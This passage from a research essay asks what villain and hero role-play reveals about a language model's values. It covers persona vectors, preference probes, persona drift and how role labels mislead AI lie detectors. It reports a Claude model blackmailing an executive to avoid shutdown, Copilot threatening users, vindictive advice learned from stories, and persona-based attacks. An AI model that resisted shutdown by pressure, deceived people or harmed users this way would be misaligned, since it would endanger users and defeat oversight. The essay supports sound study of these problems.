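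They also checked which kinds of evil their answers contained, using four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: evil as a means to an end, revenge for wounded pride, harm in the service of an ideal, and cruelty for pleasure. Wounded pride and idealism were rare throughout, so we can learn little from their vector about fanatics, even though most moral scales would rate a fanatic as much a villain as a sadist.

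### How early the direction forms

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when a model acquires such vectors. They used OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers have published copies saved during training. The early copies couldn't follow a system prompt, so the researchers instead described a character ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm…") and asked what Alex would do.

A working evil vector could be extracted after only 0.22% of pre-training. It may form even earlier, but the extraction method only works on a model that can write coherent sentences. The vector then changed a good deal, and the earliest versions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final one (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The early vectors could still steer the finished chatbot, so safety training had not erased the direction. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results,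 although its early evil vectors had almost no effect on the finished chatbot.

Among the later stages of training, DPO, which uses people's preferences between replies, weakened the effect of the evil vector the most. Jun and colleagues found that a larger OLMo model became much worse at playing immoral characters at the same stage. Because the two studies used different methods, together they are fairly good evidence that DPO suppresses villains in this family of models. The evil vector still had some effect after DPO, so the model probably hadn't lost the ability to act as a villain.

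The vectors were fairly weak, though. In a test on the base model, evil scores averaged 1.6 out of 100 without steering and rose by 10 to 13 points with it, depending on whether the vector came from descriptions, dialogue or narration. The scores varied widely, so steering probably left many answers unchanged and made a few much more evil.

### Training on stories about good characters

There is less evidence about heroes, partly because a chatbot already behaves well and has less room to improve. In most of the work, researchers add text about well-behaved AI systems to a model's training data before the model is turned into a chatbot. According to a summary in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), models trained on text saying that AIs behave well later behaved better on a variety of measures, and models trained on text saying the opposite behaved worse.

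Training on stories seems to be a relatively weak way to create a hero character. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), two kinds of fiction about virtuous AIs reduced bad behaviour less than plainer text about how an AI behaves in specific high-stakes situations. This may be because many of a story's words describe scenery, plot and other characters. The comparison also favoured the plain text because it covered the same kind of high-stakes situation as the tests, while most of the stories did not.

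The characters don't have to be AIs. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person helping another. In 100 of them, the person asking for help turned rude, and the helper responded with friendly but subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave such advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. GPT-4.1 trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of conversations with rude users. So 1.7% of the stories were enough to make an otherwise helpful character sometimes vindictive toward rude users, which a test with only polite users would have missed.

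The model could also pick up a trait that no character stated. In another set of stories, the helper gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested they disliked the work. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6, an open model, was less likely to choose a spreadsheet task.

*Story Imprinting* describes an *affinity effect*, in which a model's persona takes on traits mainly from characters who resemble it. In one test, when characters were told not to do something, the helpful ones started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The Assistant mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees. When a system prompt made the model unhelpful and dismissive, the dismissive characters' habits had more influence.

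If the effect holds in larger-scale training, a patient, honest librarian may make a better hero than a paladin with a sword. The effect might also help explain why Vetter and colleagues' web pages about villains had so little influence, since a fantasy warlord is nothing like an assistant. Both ideas still need testing. *Story Imprinting* used stories written by language models, so it can't show whether human fiction would have the same effect.

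It is also unclear whether a hero persona created this way lasts through later training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews several attempts with conflicting results. In one, the improvement persisted through training by reward. In another, it tended to disappear once the model learned to reason step by step, and there was no clear benefit in realistic conversations and tasks.

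## Judging what the results say about the model's own values

A villain's conduct can reveal a model's own values only if the model has some, and theorists disagree about whether it does. They also disagree about whether "the model" means the network that produces the text, the Assistant, or something that plays the Assistant.

### Who might hold the values

On the *simulator view*, the network that produces the characters has no values of its own. A base model will write a murderer's next line as readily as a saint's, but it doesn't share the murderer's goals, and it will write his capture if the story calls for it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses a version of this idea, called the operating system view, and compares the network to the laws of physics, which don't control people for purposes of their own. Safety training might add something like a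 content filter, but on this view a filter isn't a goal.

In *persona selection*, the account that Marks and colleagues find useful, a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training picks out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs or values to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as a reader can discuss what someone in a novel wants. On this account, the Assistant's values explain most of what a chatbot does.

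Their evidence includes behaviour that developers are unlikely to have trained on purpose. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". They also wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a reminder not to reveal its secret goal, and the model went on to name that goal as making paperclips, a common aim of rogue AIs in stories. The paperclip goal almost certainly came from those stories, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring a model's values from its output.

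The third view is that a single agent plays all the characters. In the extreme version, the agent is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the Assistant for inscrutable reasons and could stop at any time. In a milder version, it is an actor with a fairly human psychology. A faithful actor keeps his own goals out of the performance, while an unfaithful one might change the performance to serve them, for example by having Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. Marks and colleagues also describe a halfway case, in which training produces a simple mechanism for switching between characters. If a company rewarded a model for keeping users talking, the mechanism might select whichever character kept them talking longest, even though none of the characters cared about doing so.

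| View | Where the values would be | What a villain run could show about them |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | In each character, while it lasts | What the model takes a villain to be like |
| Persona selection | In the Assistant | Whether the Assistant's habits break through |
| One agent behind the masks | In the agent | Only what the agent lets slip |

The first two views are compatible because the Assistant could be the only character that matters in practice and still have nothing behind it. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains.

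They do offer some evidence about a hidden agent. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file. An agent with its own goals might have done something more purposeful, so they count this against the stronger shoggoth views.

Another of their tests is harder to explain. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user said they would pose an easy dice problem if a coin came up heads and ask for help with mass poisoning if it came up tails. The message broke off before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, Claude favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, whereas its base model gave each outcome about half the probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't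 supposed to be writing. Perhaps an agent behind the Assistant was steering events, or perhaps training the Assistant had also changed the network's predictions about everyone else. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle the matter.

### What villain and hero runs are worth as evidence

Suppose that a model does have values of some kind, and that a researcher wants to know whether they are decent or malicious. Bayes' rule gives the odds of malice after a run in which the model does harm:

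$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{harm})}{P(\text{decent} \mid \text{harm})} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{decent})} \times \frac{P(\text{harm} \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{harm} \mid \text{decent})}$$

The last fraction measures how much the run should change the researcher's mind. With some invented rates of harm, it works out as follows:

| Profile | Decent model does harm | Malicious model does harm | Harm multiplies the odds of malice by | No harm multiplies them by |
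|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villain | 80% | 95% | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| None | 1% | 20% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Hero | 1% | 5% | 5 | 0.96 |

Harmful behavior under a villain prompt is very weak evidence that a model's own values are bad, because a model with good values that agrees to play the part will also do harm. The behavior does show that the model can do the harm and will comply with the prompt. The model may be capable of more harm than the test shows, since models often play villains badly. Compliance also matters, because a developer may want the model to decline certain parts.

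Harm that goes beyond the profile is more informative than harm the profile calls for. If the profile describes a miser and the model makes him a sadist, the profile doesn't explain the sadism. Almost any cruelty fits a bare "villain" label, so researchers who want to detect what the model adds should write a narrower profile.

The researcher learns even less from good conduct under a hero prompt, because a model that follows instructions will usually play a hero well, whether it is malicious or decent. Good conduct here also doesn't show how the model behaves by default, since the prompt may be the only reason for it. Harmful conduct under a hero prompt is more worrying, but the researcher would first have to rule out that the model misunderstood the task.

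A model playing a villain may do no harm because it has good values, because it dropped the role, or because a filter blocked the harmful text. Repeating the run a thousand times gives an accurate rate of harm, but that rate is hard to interpret because nobody knows what rate to expect from a decent model playing a villain.

### What the hero and the villain have in common

If a model behaves the same way as a hero and as a villain, the difference between the profiles can't explain the behaviour, so it may come from the model itself. In the ultimatum game, for instance, five of the small models that Ferraz and colleagues tested accepted every offer under every profile, from considerate to ruthless.

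Behaviour that stays the same across personas may not reflect the model's own values. The task may have one sensible answer, as when both characters leave a burning building, or the model may have ignored both profiles. The model may also have a habit unrelated to values. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was correct, answered "No", and then apologised and corrected itself. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple arithmetic questions. That bias would not be a value even if it persisted across every persona.

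A model that holds a value should pursue the same end in different situations, even when that takes different actions. Suppose the hero and the villain both tell the truth in a negotiation. The researcher could give them more to lose by being honest, move the scene to a hospital, or make silence deceptive. If both characters still avoid deceiving anyone, the model's preference for honesty becomes a reasonable explanation. Moral robustness doesn't provide this evidence because it concerns consistency within a single persona.

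Even if the hero and villain show no shared preference, the model might still have one that the villain's instructions override every time. Behaviour alone can't rule this out, which is a good reason to also examine the model's internals.

### Measuring a preference inside the model

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model represents its preferences the same way when it plays different characters. They used two open models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B.

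They began with choices. The model saw two tasks and picked one to complete, with the order of the tasks randomised. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary requests to chatbots, competition mathematics and harmful requests. From the choices they estimated a *utility* for each task, which is a number for how strongly the model prefers it. They used a Thurstonian model, which treats the appeal of task $i$ as varying around an average $\mu_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. In its usual form, the probability of choosing task $i$ over task $j$ is

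$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two tasks have utilities of 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model picks the first about 92% of the time.

Next, they trained a *linear probe*, which predicts something from a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal activity. If $x$ is the activity at the end of the request, the predicted utility is

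$$\hat{\mu} = w^{\top}x + b$$

They call the list of weights $w$ the preference vector. They fitted it to 4,000 tasks with no persona prompt, so it came entirely from the Assistant's choices. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

A probe could do this by recognising the topic, since the Assistant likes some topics more than others. But the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 on topics that were not in the probe's training data. Another probe, trained on the output of a *text encoder* (a program that represents a text's content as numbers), did less well in both models.

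### The evil persona

Gilg and colleagues then gave Gemma six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a contrarian. The evil one was Damien Kross, who enjoys suffering for its own sake. They measured each character's utilities from its own choices and tested whether the Assistant's probe could predict those utilities.

Kross's utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146, so his preferences are not simply the Assistant's reversed, which would have given a correlation near −1. If the probe had only learned what the Assistant likes, its predictions should have had a similar negative correlation with Kross's utilities. Instead, its predictions from the model's activity during his runs correlated with his utilities at +0.243. With 1,000 test tasks, chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

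The positive correlation is still weak, and accounts for only about 6% of the variance in Kross's utilities. The results across all the characters are better evidence. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe for each of the seven characters, including the Assistant, and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe did better than the similarity between the two characters' preferences would predict. The average correlation was about 0.44.

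A separate test used 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. The researchers wrote a compliant reply to each request into the conversation and read the probe at the end of it. These are the average scores for harmful requests minus those for harmless ones:

| | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activity | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

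Under the Assistant persona, both probes gave harmful conversations lower scores. Under Kross, the Gemma probe gave them higher scores, but the text-encoder probe did not. The conversations had the same words for both probes, so the reversal probably reflects how Gemma was processing them. A control persona called Aura, who claims to have an inner life, reduced the difference without reversing it, so a persona prompt alone is not enough to cause the reversal.

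The control isn't perfect. The text encoder's difference also shrank by more than two points, so the wording of Kross's profile probably explains part of the change. The text-encoder probe also did reverse its scores for true and false statements when a different prompt ordered the model to lie. The clean reversal for harmful requests appeared only at the end of Gemma's replies. At the end of the request in Gemma, and at both points in Qwen, the difference shrank towards zero without crossing it.

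Kross's profile also nearly determines the result, because it lists threatening messages and sabotage among the things he wants to help with and describes constructive tasks as disgusting to him. His choices are therefore poor evidence of what Gemma would add to a less explicit villain. This matters less for the main finding, which is about how the model represents a preference, whatever its source.

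### Steering the choice

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the vector affects choices by adding it to Gemma's activity while the model read one task and subtracting it while the model read the other. At the strongest setting shown, the Assistant chose the favoured task about 99% of the time, compared with 1% when they reversed the signs. A random vector had no effect. Across the six other characters, the same method moved the average rate of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to 95%.

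Kross chose the harmless task when the vector pushed him towards it, even though this went against his profile. This counts against the possible objection that the vector only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely, because it should then have pushed him towards the harmful task every time.

On open-ended questions, where there is no second task to choose, the vector made characters more like themselves. A judge model's rating of Kross's evilness rose from 3.14 to 4.9, while the Assistant's stayed at 1.02, close to the bottom of the scale. The vector therefore seems to represent something like "favourable" rather than good or evil, and the character determines what counts as favourable.

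Steering with the vector can change Gemma's choices, but the model doesn't seem to depend on it. When Gilg and colleagues removed that direction from the model's activity, 98–99% of its choices stayed the same, while removing a random direction changed more of them. Other parts of the network must carry enough information to make the choices without it. The steering range is also somewhat exploratory, because the researchers chose it after seeing results from the larger test.

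### Shared machinery, but no clear shared preference

These results suggest that Gemma uses some of the same machinery to represent different characters' preferences, but they don't imply that the characters share any preferences.

Gilg and colleagues examined the probes' errors for signs of a preference common to all the characters. If every character retained some of the Assistant's preferences, a probe trained on the slacker and applied to the mathematician should err toward the Assistant's preferences. They tested 30 such pairs. After controlling for the preferences of the character being tested, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the character they were trained on, and at only 0.29 with the Assistant's.

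The remaining resemblance to the Assistant did not stand out. After the researchers also controlled for the preferences of the probe's original character, the mathematician ranked first and the Assistant second, with Aura and a power-hungry strategist about level with the Assistant. The researchers conclude that they have found no clear preference that belongs to the model regardless of which character it plays.

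That is evidence against a masked agent that resembles the Assistant. It is much weaker evidence against the alien version that Marks and colleagues describe, because an alien's preferences needn't resemble the Assistant's. Such an agent might also have no preference between maths problems and short stories, in which case these choices would never expose it.

The results also differ between the two models in important ways. The Qwen probe predicted utilities better than Gemma's, yet steering with it hardly affected choices. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, the largest swing was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist and found almost no transfer between the sadist's preferences and the Assistant's, with correlations of −0.10 in one direction and +0.05 in the other.

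Fine-tuning alone may not explain the failure, because in Llama 3.1 8B a probe trained on the ordinary model did predict the preferences of fine-tuned characters. One of those characters, which hid malice in helpful-looking advice, had results similar to Kross's. Its utilities correlated at −0.14 with the ordinary model's and at about +0.25 with the probe's predictions.

Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to reuse internal mechanisms that a larger one can keep separate. But Qwen also has a different architecture, which sends each token through only part of the network, and other researchers have found such models harder to steer. Because the two main models differ in size, developer and design, the experiments cannot show which difference matters. They also cannot show whether the preferences of a leading commercial model would follow its characters in this way.

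### The default is a character too

A model's behavior without a persona is the most direct evidence about the values that users will meet, because nobody has told it to be good or bad. The exact wording of the default prompt may not matter much. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma that it was a helpful assistant, its utilities correlated at 0.975 with those from runs without that sentence.

*The Assistant Axis* measures how far a model has moved from its default character, the Assistant. The researchers had three open models from 2024 and 2025 play 275 roles and recorded each model's average internal activity in each role. They then subtracted the roles' average from the Assistant's, as is done to compute a persona vector. The further a reply's activity lies in the resulting direction, the more the model is acting as the Assistant. This direction roughly matches the main way in which the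 characters differ from one another. The Assistant lies near one end, close to consultants and reviewers, while bards and ghosts lie near the other.

To study drift, the researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another language model playing the user. No system prompt assigned a persona. All three models stayed close to the Assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but drifted well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. In one conversation, a user who believed he was uncovering an AI's consciousness mentioned that his family was worried, and Qwen 3 32B told him that he was "touching the edges of something real".

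The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variance in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model moved from its previous reply. A default measured with single homework questions may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in a long, emotional conversation.

A model playing a villain can also drift back toward the Assistant, which is a problem for villain experiments. The researchers told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, then mixed in ordinary requests for explanations. After enough of these, Qwen was back in the Assistant's usual range, and in half of the runs it refused the next harmful request after complying with the earlier ones. A villain persona may fade in the same way over many turns of practical work, so it is worth checking again near the end of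 a long task that the model is still in character.

An angel and a demon lie similarly far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so distance from the Assistant doesn't measure how wicked a persona is. Still, across all the roles, models that began further from the Assistant were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39–0.52. When the researchers kept the activity from falling below the Assistant's typical level, harmful replies to persona-based attacks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. Much of the models' restraint therefore seems to belong to the Assistant persona, as the persona selection view would predict.

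When the researchers steered two base models along the same axis, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants. Safety training seems to have built the Assistant from helpful people in the training text and added the knowledge of being an AI. The values in the default condition thus come partly from a developer's design and partly from a stock character. None of the models was a frontier or reasoning model, and the users were simulated, so drift in current commercial products could be larger or smaller.

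Even without a persona prompt, a model may be playing a character other than the Assistant. Understanding AI describes a test in which a Claude model had access to a fictional company's email. It learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. In some runs it tried to blackmail him. Nobody had called the model a villain, but the company's email system held only 11 messages, and they pointed rather clearly towards blackmail. Sharan Maiya, a researcher who trains models' characters, told Understanding AI that bad behaviour at the climax of such a story is not very surprising. The model may have been completing the plot. A fair test of the default would also need versions in which the plot doesn't lead towards blackmail.

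### Harm done in character

The practical reply to this debate is that a model can do the same harm whichever of the three views of its values is correct. Whether the model was completing a plot wouldn't matter to the executive in the emails, just as it didn't matter to the people who read Grok's MechaHitler posts. Understanding AI also recounts how, in February 2024, users prompted Microsoft's Copilot into calling itself SupremacyAGI and threatening them with torture. A chatbot that can only write can't carry out such a threat, but an agent that plays a thief and has access to a bank account can actually empty it.

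Someone who has to decide whether to release a model therefore needs two numbers for each character: how often the model ends up in that role, and how often it does harm there. If $P(p)$ is the share of sessions in which the model plays character $p$ and $r_p$ is the rate of harm in those sessions, the overall rate is

$$R = \sum_p P(p)\, r_p$$

In an invented example, the model plays a villain in one session in 10,000 and does harm in 45% of those, while the Assistant does harm in one session in 10,000. The villain then accounts for about 31% of harmful sessions. A villain experiment gives an estimate of $r_p$ for this sum, which is useful even if the model has no values. It doesn't give $P(p)$, which depends on how often users ask for villains and how often the model drifts into playing one unasked.

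The practical reply works less well for situations that nobody has tested. A developer can reduce the harm by blocking villain prompts and keeping the model close to the Assistant if the harm comes only from the role. But if it comes from an agent that also plays the Assistant, those measures could leave the danger in place and remove its most visible sign.

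## Deciding when a role label can serve as ground truth

A developer who wants to detect harm that a model might do in character needs labelled examples to train a detector. Villain runs are easy to label because the researcher already knows which runs had the villain prompt. But the label "villain" records only what the researcher asked for, so a detector scored against it can score perfectly just by recognising the request.

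### What "villain" might refer to

Suppose that a model plays a villainous used-car dealer, and that in one run the dealer truthfully tells a customer that the brakes are worn. The run still carries the label "villain", which a researcher could take as a fact about five different things:

| What the label may stand for | In this run | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction given | Play a villain | Read the prompt |
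| The character portrayed | A crook, or possibly an honest dealer | Compare the portrayal with the profile |
| The act done | A truthful warning | Check what the dealer said against the facts |
| The intention behind it | Perhaps to sell the customer a dearer car | Change the situation and see whether the act changes |
| The model's values | Unknown | Compare many roles and examine the model's internals |

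A role label is certain only as a record of the instruction, which the researcher wrote. The model may refuse the role or soften it, and even a well-played villain may do nothing wrong if honesty suits his plans. For example, the character labeled Chaotic Evil did a good deed by reporting a prison warden's abuse.

### A perfect detector that scores 70%

Suppose a researcher has 100 villain runs, and 30 of them contain no wrongdoing. One detector flags exactly the 70 runs that contain a wrongful act. Another flags all 100, because all of them are written in a villainous style. A detector's *recall* is the share of the cases it should flag that it does flag.

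| | Act detector | Style detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall against the role label | 70/100 = 70% | 100/100 = 100% |
| Recall against wrongful acts | 70/70 = 100% | 70/70 = 100% |
| False alarms in the 30 harmless runs | 0 | 30 |

A researcher who scored against the role label would choose the style detector, although it can't tell a harmless villain from a harmful one. Rescoring against acts doesn't lower its recall, so only the false alarms show the problem in these runs.

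For a perfect act detector,

$$\text{recall against the role label} = P(\text{wrongful act} \mid \text{villain prompt})$$

so its 70% describes how often the villains misbehaved and has nothing to do with how good the detector is.

### Probes trained on instructed lying

This problem has come up in research on lie detection. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on a model's internal activity while it processed true scientific statements. Each statement followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The statements were the same in both cases, so the label "dishonest" recorded only the instruction. They trained another probe on short role-plays in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

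An earlier study reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code had set the alarm threshold from individual tokens instead of whole replies. When they corrected this, the detection rate on the role-play test fell to 73.2%.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined the labels by giving three models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. Each model answered about 100 questions per persona, once in character and once as the Assistant. After filtering, 8,916 responses remained, and the first author checked the retained questions, labels and answers by hand.

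Every false answer in this dataset follows a persona prompt, and every true one follows "You are a helpful assistant." A probe could therefore get a perfect score by recognising the prompt. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues also put both the true and false answers after the same persona prompt. The scores below are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, meaning the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false answer above every true one.

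| What the probe learned from | Answers under their own prompts | Both answers under the persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Short role-plays (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt (Cundy and Gleave) | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Simple facts, some with orders to answer wrongly (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 |

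The probe that learned only from instructions fell below chance. The performance of Cundy and Gleave's probe hardly changed, probably because the prompt was never a useful clue in its training data.

Recognising the prompt is one possible reason for these drops, and detecting obedience is another. After a flat-earther prompt, the true answer is the disobedient one, so a probe that had learned to detect obedience would rank the answers the wrong way round. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this separately with questions where the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. Almost every earlier probe did worse than chance, and Cundy and Gleave's scored 0.032. The team's own probe scored 1.000, but they had designed its training data to remove this confusion, and they say the result is no surprise.

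### Whether playing a liar counts as lying

A researcher with a perfect record of what a model said may still not know why the model said it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) want to detect *strategic deception*, which means systematically trying to give someone else a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They think it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character is doing this, since an actor who says false things on stage isn't trying to fool the audience.

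Smith and colleagues take one of their examples from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. The model plays a secret service agent who knows about a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him that it was, but surrounded this false answer with prose about the agent's ramrod-straight posture. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think the model was writing fiction.

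They also asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to come up in real use. Most of the models rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked to guess the prompt author's job, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered AI safety researcher. As they admit, asking about realism strongly hints that a prompt may be artificial, so these answers don't show that the model had doubts while it was playing the agent.

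A prompt can also change what the model seems to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then struggled to get Gemini to drop the claim. With the MASK characters, one message telling the model it could stop role-playing was almost always enough. If the Qwen prompt did change Gemini's belief, Gemini was being honest when it falsely said "I am Qwen."

Research on animals suggests a way to test for intention. A dog that whines at the door may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, habit is the more likely explanation. The same test would work on a model playing a car dealer who lies about the brakes. If the customer mentions that a mechanic has already inspected them, a dealer who lies to mislead has little reason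 to continue. A model that keeps lying may only be producing lines that fit the role. A model that stops has adapted to the customer, but the character might do that too.

Labeling statements as false is much easier than labeling them as intentionally deceptive. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the Assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie, even if the persona would believe it. They chose this definition because a false answer misinforms the user either way. It is sensible for catching misinformation, but it also counts a flat-earther persona's sincere claims that the Earth is flat as lies, so their results can't show whether a probe detects an intention to deceive.

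### Labels based on what the model believes

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) avoids role labels in one of its tests by comparing a model's own answers. The model answers multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it gives one answer when the question is worded neutrally and a different one when the user wants to build a bioweapon, the second answer counts as a lie.

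The label is better than "told to lie", but still far from perfect. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers marked as correct in the samples from Llama 3.3 70B. It disputed the marked answer in 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect detector would agree with only 87% of the "honest" labels and 66% of the "lie" labels, for an average of 76.5%. That estimate is probably too low, because the checking model also makes mistakes, and a "lie" label can be right even when the marked answer is wrong: a model that contradicts a wrong belief under pressure is still saying something it doesn't believe. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much the errors affect published results.

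A model can also lack the intention to deceive when its role label correctly predicts a wrong answer. Smith and colleagues tried an early version of this test on Gemma 3 27B, which had to reply with a single letter. It often gave a wrong letter and then explained that this was "a deliberate attempt to disrupt your stated goal". Because Gemma announced the sabotage, it was hardly deception.

Sometimes the wording of a reply isn't enough to determine the label. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had been given that goal in training, so the same denial was a lie only when that model gave it. Their probe separated the two almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995).

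A label based on training also needs checking, because training, like other instructions, can fail. Cooney and colleagues retested a model that other researchers had trained to believe its user was female. On new tasks where the user's gender mattered indirectly, the model assumed a male user 23% of the time. If the model doesn't believe the user is female, it isn't lying when it denies this.

### Impostors who tell the truth

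Social deduction games seem to offer more natural labels, because lying is part of the rules. In *Among Us*, most players are crewmates who complete tasks on a spaceship, and one or more are secretly impostors who kill them. After someone finds a body, the survivors discuss who did it and vote to eject a suspect. A researcher could label everything an impostor says as deceptive and everything a crewmate says as honest.

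Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games with Llama 3.2 as every player. Gemini classified 98.1% of the impostors' remarks as *directives*, which try to get someone to do something, such as "Let's all check Electrical next." Such a suggestion may be part of a plot, but it isn't a lie, and crewmates say the same thing.

Of the deceptive remarks, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal statements that mislead while remaining technically true. Only 2.2% were falsification, or outright lying, and 0.7% were concealment. The rest were unclassified or missing. A lie detector that correctly ignored nearly everything the impostors said would therefore score poorly if the impostor role were used as ground truth.

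*Lies We Can See* (2026) reports almost the opposite pattern from 192 games in which models could also see and move around. Falsification made up 36.9% of all coded acts and equivocation about 0.6%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the other study's, because the total includes physical acts such as stalking and killing. But this study found about 60 falsifications per equivocation, while the other found about 41 equivocations per falsification. The paper suggests that impostors have less need to hedge when they can fake a task or follow a victim, though different models and coding rules could also explain the difference. Both studies used the label "impostor", but it was a poor guide to what the players did.

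A crewmate's statement isn't always true, since crewmates can make mistakes or accuse an innocent player in good faith. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore labelled statements from *Among Us* by both the speaker's role and whether the statement was true, and used 1,616 statements from each of the four combinations. Because they chose equal numbers, the dataset doesn't show how often impostors lie.

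### How the role leaks into the score

*Leakage* happens when a judge or detector has access to the label it is supposed to work out. In *Lies We Can See*, for example, the judge model's prompt includes the list of roles and an instruction to tag only the impostors. This is reasonable for describing how impostors deceive, but it means that no crewmate can be tagged. The perfect match between deception and the impostor role is therefore a result of the prompt and is not evidence about the players.

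Cooney and colleagues removed the system prompt before their judge read a conversation, so that the judge couldn't see any instruction to lie. This step is essential but may not be enough, because a model often names its own role ("as a humble villain, I…") or writes stage directions about its wicked smile. A probe has a further source of leakage because it reads the model's internal activity, which the prompt has already affected. Deleting the prompt from the transcript doesn't undo that effect.

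Subtler clues can leak the label too. If a model wrote all the lies and researchers inserted all the honest replies, a probe could learn to tell the model's writing from inserted text. Hollinsworth and colleagues added inserted replies to the parts of their dataset where the model wrote its own, and balanced the lengths of honest and dishonest conversations. They also reused the bioweapon questions from Liars' Bench and deleted the user's harmful request from 5,022 of the 8,000 rows. A probe can't use the request as a clue in those rows, but the deletion also removed the model's reason for lying.

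A quick test for leakage is to have someone guess the role from the edited transcripts. If they are right 95% of the time, the raters aren't blind, even if the file names hide the role. It may then be better to give the raters a list of actions without the dialogue. In a game, a program can sometimes do the labelling. For example, if an impostor claims to have been in Medbay but the game's log shows him in Electrical, the program can mark the claim as false without anyone having to judge his tone.

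### Better labels

The basic remedy is to record the role and the act in separate columns. The role comes from the prompt, and the act comes from the game's log or from raters who apply a written definition of a wrongful act without knowing the role. If the researcher also wants to study intention, it can go in a third column, with "unclear" as an allowed answer.

At least two people should label the same runs, and the researcher should report how far they agree beyond chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

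$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose that two raters each find wrongdoing in 70 of the 100 villain runs, and that they agree on 90 runs. By chance they would agree on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.76$$

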